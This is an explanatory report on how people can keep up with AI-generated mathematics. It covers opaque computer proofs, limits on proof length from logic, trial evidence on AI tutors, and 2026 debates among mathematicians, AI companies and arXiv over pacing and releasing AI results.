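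The Kepler conjecture had a similar history. It states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that ran to several hundred pages plus several gigabytes of calculations. The referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. He simplified the argument in the process, but it still depends on large calculations. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions, the problem that Cohn had tried for years to solve, takes only about 25 pages. It can exploit an exceptionally symmetrical arrangement of balls that exists in eight dimensions, and three-dimensional space may have nothing comparable.

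The most extreme example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third ($3^2+4^2=5^2$). The problem is whether every way of colouring the whole numbers red or blue makes some triple all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that it does. Their program ran on 800 processor cores for about two days and showed that a colouring with no single-coloured triple is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, which would take one person more than 300,000 years to read at 20 characters a second.

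A machine could still check the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reconstructed it in a million separate cases, and a formally verified checker confirmed them all, using 2,608 days of processor time. For ten years this was probably the clearest example of a verified but opaque theorem.

Then ChatGPT found a proof that people can read, which Leng (2026) presents in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*. Leng had first asked it to settle the problem for any finite number of colours. After ten hours it had no answer, so Leng asked for a new proof with two colours and later rewrote the result in more detail. The argument replaces red and blue with 1 and −1, multiplies the numbers assigned to each triple together in pairs, and adds up the three products. A triple of one colour gives $1+1+1=3$, and any other gives $1-1-1=-1$. If no triple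 were all one colour, every triple would give −1, and so would any average over triples. But Leng shows that over a carefully chosen family of triples, the average approaches a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so some triple must be all one colour.

The averaging step needs advanced tools that other mathematicians had developed for related problems, so the proof isn't easy. It also doesn't fully replace the old one, because it shows that a one-coloured triple must exist somewhere but not that one must appear by 7,825. Only the long computation establishes that number, and there may be no more illuminating explanation for it than the result of the search.

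### Why some proofs have to be long

These histories suggest that a long proof often has a shorter equivalent that nobody has found yet. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) asks whether the same is true of opaque AI proofs. It suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length for readers who already know a shared library of concepts. Definitions can make a proof much shorter. If each of 30 definitions uses the one before it twice, a single symbol for the last definition replaces more than a billion of the original symbols.

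Size can't be the only criterion, and Letovsky allows that there may be others. The program that produced the 200-terabyte proof is tiny by comparison, but someone who reads the program still doesn't learn why the theorem is true. An argument from logic also shows that good definitions can't shorten every proof to a readable length.

Suppose a computer could calculate a formula $f(n)$ such that every provable statement of $n$ symbols had a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. The computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by listing every string of symbols up to that length and checking whether any of them was a proof of the statement. The list might be very long, but it would be finite, and if it contained no proof, none would exist. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. So no formula that a computer can calculate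 will work, however quickly it grows. Some theorems of $n$ symbols, for example, have no proof shorter than $10^{10^n}$ symbols.

The argument applies to any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. It still holds if proofs can include definitions, as long as the definitions count towards the proof's length.

Stronger axioms can shorten the proofs of particular theorems. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. Anyone who trusts the axioms can therefore conclude in a few lines that the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove it, by checking that no shorter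 string is a proof, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols.

Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, generalizes this. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a suitable stronger system can prove some theorems in n steps that take more than f(n) steps in the original system. People who accept a new principle may therefore be able to learn a result whose proof would be hopelessly long without it.

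Neither result shows that theorems people care about are like this. The argument about $f$ proves that such theorems exist but doesn't identify one that a number theorist would recognise, and Gödel's sentence was constructed only to be hard to prove. The logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is about lists of trees, meaning branching diagrams, in which the $k$th tree has at most $k+10$ points. If the list is long enough, some tree must fit inside a later one. In Peano arithmetic, any proof that some length is enough has at least $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ symbols, where the tower contains 1,000 twos. A tower of five twos is a number with 19,729 digits. But there is a short proof from stronger axioms that most mathematicians accept anyway.

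People also usually choose problems because they connect to something already understood, and this probably steers them away from theorems with no readable proof. An AI system that chose its own questions might not have the same bias. If it didn't, fewer of its theorems would have readable proofs than the history of human mathematics suggests.

### Whether anything is beyond everyone

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. He bases this partly on computing. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks the human mind is universal in a similar way. On this view, another intelligence could be faster or remember more than people, but people can make up the difference with computers or other aids. He compares believing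 that parts of the world can't be explained to believing in the supernatural.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Suppose a Go program needs a billion multiplications to assess a position. A person who did one every ten seconds would reach the program's assessment in about 300 years, without knowing why the position was good. Deutsch could sensibly reply that the person should look for an explanation instead of copying the program, but then universality no longer guarantees success, because the explanation also has to be short enough for somebody to grasp.

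For the same reason, extra memory helps less than it seems to. The Wikipedia reader in Hughes and colleagues' example could keep notes and look up the one forgotten definition, but someone who has to look up every line never sees how the argument fits together. Notes help even less when a proof would take longer than a lifetime to read.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys started from these limits in a 2009 article on computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is "essentially" epistemically opaque if the person couldn't know them all, given the kind of being they are. The 200-terabyte proof is essentially opaque to every human. Humphreys's definition concerns the process, while Deutsch's claim concerns what people can explain. Leng's proof shows that both can be right about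 the same theorem, because it lets people explain the result even though nobody will ever read the original computation.

The number 7,825 is a harder case for Deutsch. If it has no explanation beyond the search, that does not refute his claim, which covers only what can be explained. But this makes the claim hard to test, because its defenders can say that anything people keep failing to understand either has not been explained yet or has no explanation.

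A group of people can understand a result that none of them could learn in full alone. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to between 10,000 and 20,000 pages across hundreds of articles. At an hour a page, reading 15,000 pages would take one person more than seven years of full-time work, and few if any mathematicians have done it. Specialists still understood the parts and how they fit together, which is roughly the shared understanding that Heidari and Mohseni ask for. This understanding can be lost as the people who have it grow old, which is partly why a group of mathematicians has spent decades writing a shorter version of the proof.

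Dividing a proof among many readers helps people understand it only when each part makes sense on its own. If eight billion people divided up the 200-terabyte proof, each could read their share of about 25,000 characters in 20 minutes. Together they would have read every step, but none of them could explain why the theorem is true.

Lack of time, as with OpenAI's October papers, is a separate problem. People can ease it by choosing what to study or hiring more mathematicians, but neither would help with a proof that is a googolplex symbols long.

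In practice these situations are easy to confuse, because people don't understand the result in each of them. Nobody has a general method for showing that an opaque theorem has no readable explanation, and the ten years that the Pythagorean triples theorem went without one were little evidence that none existed. If a journal had rejected Heule and colleagues' theorem in 2016 as permanently beyond human understanding, it would have been wrong, although people may never understand why the threshold is exactly 7,825.

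## AI tutors: how far they can widen what people learn

Most AI results that people don't yet understand are probably learnable, given enough time and a good explanation. An AI system might be able to provide the explanation as well as the result. An AI tutor is a program that teaches through conversation by explaining ideas, setting problems and responding to a particular learner's mistakes. Kim and colleagues hope such tutors will stop people falling further behind. In dozens of controlled trials of tutors and ordinary chatbots, whether people learned more seems to have depended largely on whether they used the AI to understand the material or to avoid working on it.

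### Trials with students and programmers

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, ran one of the most encouraging trials of AI tutors in autumn 2023. *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) gives the preliminary results. The 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with a tutor built on ChatGPT's technology. One group started in class and the other with the tutor, then they swapped the following week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the tutor's lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much from the tutor, which implies a starting average of about 2.8.

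The trial compared the tutor with a strong alternative, a class where students solved problems together while an instructor gave feedback. Kestin and Miller think it helped that students could work at their own pace and get personal feedback. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, they also gave the tutor all the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try first. Staff supervised the home sessions over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show how many students would have used the tutor on their own.

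A less controlled chatbot can harm learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students. PsyPost reports that the students came from about fifty classes at a school in Turkey and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor designed to protect learning, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

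| Practised with | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues found that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. Its students more than doubled their practice grades, but as KQED points out, their exam results only matched those of students who had practised alone.

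Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar problem among working programmers. They asked 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everybody had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster, and it scored much lower on the quiz. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work.

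Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
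| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. So the people who used the assistant well learned about as much as those without it, but not clearly more. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

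### The wider evidence

In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in a collection could credibly test cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does their work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. For example, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform used by 6,997 American pupils. The tutor slowed their practice and didn't improve overall results on a later test. In Sierra Leone, where teachers made a Google tutor part of lessons for 1,423 pupils, scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are).

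An ordinary chatbot can sometimes produce a similar gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student to roughly the 61st percentile. A week later the advantage was 0.21, but that result could more easily be due to chance. Excluding students who admitted breaking the test rules reduces the first gain to 0.15. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect in 14 other studies at 0.19.

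Most of these trials used older models, so they may understate what today's tutors can do. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Handshake AI, is the largest recent comparison with human teachers. It covered 2,383 people preparing for questions like those in the GRE, the American graduate school admission exam. Each person spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Those with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. People with human tutors improved about as much as those with AI tutors, though the results for verbal questions alone were too uncertain to establish this.

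One AI tutor that matched the human tutors cost about 7 cents per session, while Northcutt and colleagues used $75 an hour as the price of a human tutor. They compared many AI tutors without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this tutor's result may be partly due to chance. Low cost may matter even more for research than for exam preparation, because hardly anyone could give private lessons on the Riemann proof, whereas a student can hire somebody who knows the GRE.

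Learners can't always tell whether a tutor has helped. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' trial were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged better, as those who worked without AI reported learning more and had in fact learned more. If a laboratory relied on people's reports that they had learned a result from a tutor, it could easily claim to meet the learnability requirement when they hadn't learned it. The trials avoid this problem by testing people without AI, much as Heidari and Mohseni propose for researchers.

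### Experts and new results

Mathematicians who want to learn from an AI-generated proof differ from high-school students because they know which questions to ask and can often spot a bad answer. Some studies suggest that experienced people learn more from AI than less experienced people do. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Among most users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to elite contests. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the difference. The best programmers may have used AI differently or had other advantages.

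Evidence about teaching advanced professional skills is thinner. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies in which a total of 268 people practised surgery in simulations. Participants taught by AI tutors received slightly higher ratings from experts than those taught by human experts, but the review reports that this evidence is of low certainty.

Even these learners were acquiring skills that other people already had. Nearly all the trials taught material with known answers. Kestin could give his tutor the solutions because physicists had worked them out long ago, and Northcutt and colleagues hired former GRE question writers to produce their tests. For a new result that nobody has mastered, no human expert can supply the solutions or write the tests, and there may be no person who can correct the tutor's mistakes.

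Northcutt and colleagues let students object to the answers their tutors gave to practice problems. With one small model, students objected to about 11% of the answers in mathematics. Some of those objections were surely wrong, but a teacher could settle each one. For a new proof, Lean could settle whether a step is valid, but it would help less with a tutor's explanation of why the step is there. Suppose a tutor told a number theorist that the Riemann proof needs chains of about $\sqrt x$ theta lifts because shorter chains would give too weak an estimate. Lean has checked that the proof works with chains of that length, but that doesn't show that shorter ones would fail, so the number theorist could learn a false reason for the chains' length.

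It is also hard to write an exam on something no examiner understands. Researchers could instead ask people to use the new idea. They might give two groups of number theorists the same AI-generated proof, provide a tutor to only one group, and a month later ask both to prove a related theorem unaided. The proof assistant Lean could check their answers. This would be slow and expensive and require specialist participants, but it would measure much more directly whether tutors can help people keep up with research.

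Grandmasters learned something new by studying AlphaZero's moves, but that experiment involved only four people and no explanations in words. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a much simpler idea. Its 1,155 participants played a game in which they chose ten moves through a network and won or lost points on each move. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach moves worth 400 points. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid losses. A simple learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

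The researchers put people into groups of five generations. Each generation after the first could watch and copy players from the one before. Half the groups had three of the programs in their first generation, and the other half had only people.

| | People only | People and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 15 | 15 |
| Never used the best strategy | 14 | 0 |
| Used it for a time | 1 | 6 |
| People used it in every generation | 0 | 9 |

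In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In the other groups, people were still using it several generations after the programs were gone, and about 30% to 50% of those who could have learned it described it in their own words. So people can learn and pass on something they would almost never have discovered. But they learned by copying, not from a tutor, and the strategy fits into one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game so that the strategy was hard to find and easy to learn. They contrast this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

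### What a tutor cannot do for the learner

Cohn, who compares unexplained proofs to technical debt, doubts that even an excellent tutor can make understanding easy. He argues that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it from a book, a video or a personal tutor. People have to question, reconstruct and explore the ideas themselves, which is why mathematics students solve problems and doctoral students write dissertations.

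The trials mostly support this. Students who let a chatbot solve their practice problems did worse in the exam, and Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of programmers who worked without AI to the errors they had to fix themselves. However, Cohn argues against passive learning, and a good tutor can make people more active. Cohn accepts that tutors can guide people in the right direction. How well tutors help people keep up with AI depends on how much of the work they leave to the learner.

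Some of the effort of learning is wasted. A mathematician reading a new proof may spend a day working out what a symbol means, or a week on background that turns out to be unnecessary. In one of the trials in Walker and colleagues' review, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from an AI model on practice tasks. Some got the answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints first. The hints led students to make more mental effort, but those who got immediate answers learned more. This suggests that extra effort doesn't always lead to more learning, and that tutors shouldn't always withhold answers.

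A tutor can also choose a route that suits the learner. A geometer and a specialist in prime numbers will lack different parts of the background to the Riemann proof. A written guide has to put everything in one order, but a tutor could skip whatever each reader already knows. Kestin was sceptical about this at the time of his trial. He told KQED that AI was good at introducing new material but not at tasks that require knowing a lot about a person, such as choosing an explanation that suits them. He had also seen signs that his tutor helped with basic homework problems but not advanced ones. Newer models are probably better at both, but the physics trial doesn't show that.

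If Cohn is right, the part of the work that people must do themselves limits how much faster any tutor can make them. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours to learn a proof and wastes 60 of them on confusing notation and irrelevant background. A tutor that removed all 60 would leave 40 hours, making the mathematician 2.5 times as fast. If a share $p$ of the original time is necessary, a tutor can multiply the speed of learning by at most $1/p$. A tutor could therefore make people ten times as fast only if at least 90% of their time had been wasted.

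The real value of $p$ is hard to know. The trials measure how much people learn in a fixed time, not how much time they need to master something. Some effort that looks wasted may also be useful, as Tao believes his struggles with Bourgain's papers were. A better tutor might also find exercises that teach the same idea in half the time, so the necessary part could shrink too.

### How much time tutors could buy

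A tutor could help a great deal with one proof and still make little difference to whether people keep up with AI. Suppose that AI systems produce $a$ results a month at first and that this rate doubles every $D$ months. After $t$ months it is $a\cdot 2^{t/D}$. If people can learn $u$ results a month, output overtakes uptake when $a\cdot 2^{t/D}=u$, so

$$t_{\text{without}}=D\log_2\frac{u}{a}$$

If tutors multiply uptake by $k$, people can learn $ku$ results a month, and the same calculation gives

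$$t_{\text{with}}=D\log_2\frac{ku}{a}=D\log_2\frac{u}{a}+D\log_2 k$$

Tutors therefore delay the point at which people start to fall behind by $D\log_2 k$ months. The delay depends only on how fast output doubles ($D$) and how much the tutors help ($k$). The values in the following examples are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Results a month at the start | 25 | 25 |
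| Results people can learn a month without tutors | 100 | 100 |
| Output doubles every | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tutors multiply uptake by | 2.5 | 10 |
| Without tutors, output overtakes uptake after | 12 months | 24 months |
| With tutors, output overtakes uptake after | about 20 months | about 64 months |
| Time gained | about 8 months | about 40 months |

If AI output doubles every six months, the perfect tutor that saved the mathematician 60 hours out of 100 would let people keep up for eight months longer. Even a tutor that made people learn a thousand times as fast would add only about five years. If output is already ahead, tutors may not let people catch up at all. For example, if 100 results arrive each month and people learn 20, a tutor would have to make them learn more than five times as fast for them to keep up even briefly.

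The formula assumes that people want to learn every result, or at least a fixed share of them. If they want only the 50 most important results each month, however many appear, a tutor that raised the number they could learn from 20 to 50 would let them keep up indefinitely. Somebody would still have to pick out the right 50, and those results would have to get no harder to learn.

It also assumes that output keeps doubling at the same pace. If output started at 25 results a month and rose by five each month instead, people who could learn 100 a month would fall behind after 15 months. Tutors that made them 2.5 times as fast would let them keep up for 45 months, a gain of 30 months instead of eight. If output levelled off below what people could learn with tutors, they would never fall behind.

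The formula also treats every result as equally hard to learn. If proofs become longer or stranger as AI improves, though, people will learn fewer of them each month. People can't learn a result that has no explanation they could grasp, so multiplying their rate of learning doesn't help. A tutor can raise the limit on what people can learn only if it finds an explanation that people had missed.

The most hopeful exception is that uptake might keep growing too. If it doubles every $E$ months, and $E$ is longer than $D$, the time gained becomes

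$$\frac{\log_2 k}{\tfrac1D-\tfrac1E}$$

If AI output doubles every six months and the amount people can learn doubles every 12, a one-off 2.5-fold increase in what people can learn delays the point at which they fall behind by about 16 months. If both double at the same rate, people who are keeping up at the start never fall behind.

Northcutt and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which better tutors make people more capable, and more capable people make better use of the tutors and so become more capable still. They tested only the first step. Anand and Idan (2026), whose trial is in Walker and colleagues' review, found that students who were better at working with AI learned more from it, which fits the second step. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether the gains kept building on one another.

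Uptake might stop doubling quite soon. Once tutors have removed the 60 wasted hours, to keep uptake doubling they would have to keep halving the 40 hours that people must spend thinking for themselves. Training more mathematicians would also raise uptake, but a doctorate takes years, and nobody could double the number of specialists every six months.

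## Proposals to hold AI results to the pace of human understanding

If tutors can't help people learn fast enough, slowing the results down is another way to keep them learnable. Mathematicians debated this throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. Many wanted AI companies to behave differently, but they disagreed about whether a company should hold back a proof that nobody understands.

### What mathematicians asked for

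In June 2026, Alper, Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Of its 23 recommendations, 11 are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. Under the declaration, individuals should disclose the AI tools they use and take full responsibility for the results. Organisations should insist on peer review, and might require a human description of the central arguments an AI system finds. The declaration has no numbered recommendations for AI companies, but it recommends that mathematicians who work with them hold their joint projects to the same standards.

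Alper and colleagues come closest to proposing a slower pace when they discuss which tools to use. They suggest that mathematicians consider smaller or non-commercial systems, and say that preserving the values of mathematics may be "worth a delay in obtaining results". This would slow the mathematicians who agree with them, but not AI companies.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Three days later Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, identifying the new methods or citing earlier work. They want mathematicians, AI companies and society to address this urgently, but they don't propose a specific rule. Nearly 8,000 people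 had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

Tao had already proposed in his August essay that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The talk must be correct and properly credit earlier work. Tao would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has checked it. The rule covers any author, whether at a university or a company.

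How strict this proposal is depends on what counts as publishing, which Tao doesn't define. If he means only publication in a journal, a company could still post an unexplained proof online for others to study. If he means any public release, the company would have to keep the proof private.

Weinreich (2026) made the most radical proposal in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposing any use of AI in mathematics. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid it. About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in support, which led to the Association for Human Mathematics. The association had about 700 members by late September.

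### How companies and arXiv responded

The day before the medallists published their declaration, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised the company, according to Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, a Ukrainian news report. It also approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they set up the independent group AGMAI instead. On 21 September, OpenAI announced that it was working with them on how to review and communicate its results. It wrote that the pace of progress had surprised even its own mathematicians.

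The nine members of AGMAI work unpaid, and companies can ignore their advice. One member, Martin Hairer, had also signed the medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) argues that mathematicians could hardly complain about OpenAI's behaviour if they refused to say how it should improve, and that refusing would have let the company portray them as luddites. Jerome Buzzi commented below the post that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards.

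AGMAI asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do with its unreleased results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, which a clear plurality of respondents supported, are mostly against holding results back. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI tells companies to release significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them. A company that does so must then help pay for people to understand them. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it.

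OpenAI released its 722 papers about a week later. It followed some of this advice but had little time to act on the rest.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for every result | Published summaries for ten results |
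| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for fewer than half the problems |
| Have a model rewrite each proof as a readable paper | Published papers that were hard even for experts, and promised better explanations in future |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Said it would fund workshops and conferences |
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Used an internal model that outsiders couldn't try |

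Only the request to stop using closed models would have slowed the production of results, and OpenAI didn't follow it. Alpöge, at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof in November while admitting that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics around it. AGMAI's advice allows such a release, but a strict reading of Tao's rule doesn't.

The clearest limit came from arXiv, the website where mathematicians and scientists post papers before journals accept them. From 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators still have to review them, according to 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese technology reporter. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access,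 and AI*.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month protects moderators' time but doesn't test whether authors understand their papers. It allows incomprehensible papers and delays a mathematician who has three good ones ready. Gooding (2026) reports a dispute over whether the limit should apply to everyone. One person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 papers under the limit, but a company can post them on its own website. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

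### How a pacing rule could work

Anyone who writes a stricter rule has to decide what should wait for human understanding.

| What has to wait | What people can do in the meantime | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research on new problems | Study the results they already have | They also lose results they could have understood |
| Release of a result | Only its owner can study it | Outsiders can't help explain it or find errors |
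| Use of a result | Anyone can study it, but nobody may rely on it in a product or treatment | This is hard to enforce once the result is public |

For most mathematics, it seems best to publish results right away and wait to use them until people understand them, because publishing lets the most people work on understanding them. Companies should delay release only when publishing a result could itself be dangerous.

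Somebody must also decide whether people understand a result well enough. A company's own staff will feel pressure to say yes. An academic competitor could delay a result by repeatedly rejecting the explanation as inadequate. A journal could instead ask two specialists with no stake in the result, along with someone from a neighbouring field who should at least be able to follow the main ideas. But Weinreich notes that editors often struggle to find even one referee, so a shortage of referees could hold up results that people already understand.

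A prepared talk is weak evidence of understanding, since an author can memorise an explanation that an AI system wrote. Weinreich compares such an author to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without understanding either. Weinreich even applies the comparison to Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, because Tao disclosed that he had used AI to produce it.

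Unexpected questions make a talk much harder to fake. Suppose a speaker has memorised the three points that the Jacobian map sends to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A judge could ask how many points it sends to $(0,0,0)$. In Tao's construction, the answer is the number of ways to split the cubic $s^2t$ into a linear and a quadratic factor with no common factor. The only such split is $t$ and $s^2$, because $s$ and $st$ share the factor $s$, so the answer is one point. A speaker who understands the construction can work this out in a minute, and anyone can check it with algebra. The speaker should answer without AI, as students did in the tutor trials.

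A few questions can test someone's understanding of only part of a long proof. Weinreich proposes that journals certify people as "co-owners" of a result once they show the understanding we would expect of an author. Anyone could apply, even years after publication. This is fairer than letting only the original authors qualify, but Weinreich concedes that explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take a graduate course.

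Urgent results need a faster route. For Lean proofs, AGMAI suggests that if preparing one would delay a result too long, the company should release the result without one and say clearly what a computer has and hasn't checked. A pacing rule could likewise let people use an unexplained result immediately if it has passed a reliable check and is clearly labelled. An outside body should decide what is urgent, because a company could call every profitable result urgent.

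Any delay should also have a time limit. Security researchers, for example, often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Without a deadline, a rule meant to give people time would permanently block results they can't understand.

### What the rule would have delayed and what it could catch

The Riemann proof shows how a strict rule could backfire. If Alpöge had waited until he could explain everything, volunteers couldn't have started simplifying the code and other mathematicians couldn't have written their guides. Even with the proof public, those guides didn't fully derive its main estimate two weeks later, so Alpöge would probably have had to keep it private for much longer. Meanwhile, number theorists would have kept treating hundreds of theorems that depend on the hypothesis as unproved. A rule that delayed only journal publication would have avoided almost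 all of these problems.

OpenAI's sign error is a better argument for delay, because it ruined three papers and a mathematician preparing to explain the construction to experts would probably have noticed it. But if each talk took a specialist two weeks to prepare, talks on all 372 problems would take one specialist about 14 years, or 20 specialists about 37 weeks. Somebody found the error within a day of the papers appearing. A complete Lean proof would also have exposed it without anyone having to understand the argument.

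Understanding a result can reveal dangers that Lean can't, because Lean only checks whether the proof is correct. Suppose an AI system finds a fast way to solve a certain family of equations, and Lean confirms that it works. The researchers writing it up think it is a harmless result in algebra. While they prepare a talk, a colleague asks what else the method can solve, and they realise that it breaks an encryption scheme that banks use. They can then warn the banks before they publish.

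### Rivals and patients

A company that delays a result to explain it may lose the credit to one that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI released rival proofs of the same conjecture on the same day in November, so if either had spent three months preparing an explanation, the other would have been first. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) similarly argue that a complete ban would push AI use out of sight or into other research communities.

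Companies could protect their claim to a result by publishing a digital fingerprint of the proof, a short code that matches only that file. When they later released the file, anyone could confirm that it had existed on the earlier date. This would remove one reason to rush, but a company would still have to give up the publicity of announcing first.

Holding back publication can also help the company that owns the result, because its researchers can build on the proof while everyone else is still working on the problem. In September, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones, so a doctoral student could have spent that time on a question the company had already answered. Сизов adds that when a lab notices a promising approach, it can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the researchers behind it, which gives researchers a reason to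 keep their work secret. A fair rule would therefore have to restrict how a company uses its unpublished results, and outsiders would find that very hard to check.

In medicine, delay can cost lives. Suppose a new treatment would save $L$ lives a month, and waiting for an explanation takes $d$ months. Suppose also that there is a probability $q$ that the explanation reveals a hidden fault, which would otherwise have killed $H$ people. On average, waiting saves lives only if

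$$qH>Ld$$

If the treatment would save 100 lives a month and the explanation takes six months, waiting would lose 600 lives. If the explanation has a 5% chance of revealing a fault, waiting would save more lives than it loses, on average, only if the fault would kill more than 12,000 people.

This calculation favours speed for most treatments that have passed good clinical trials. But researchers can often look for an explanation during the trials. If a trial takes three years and the explanation takes six months, the explanation adds no delay. Waiting is also easier to justify when a fault could harm a huge number of people before anyone noticed, as with a treatment that doctors would give to nearly everybody.

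### Whether experts are protecting their own standing

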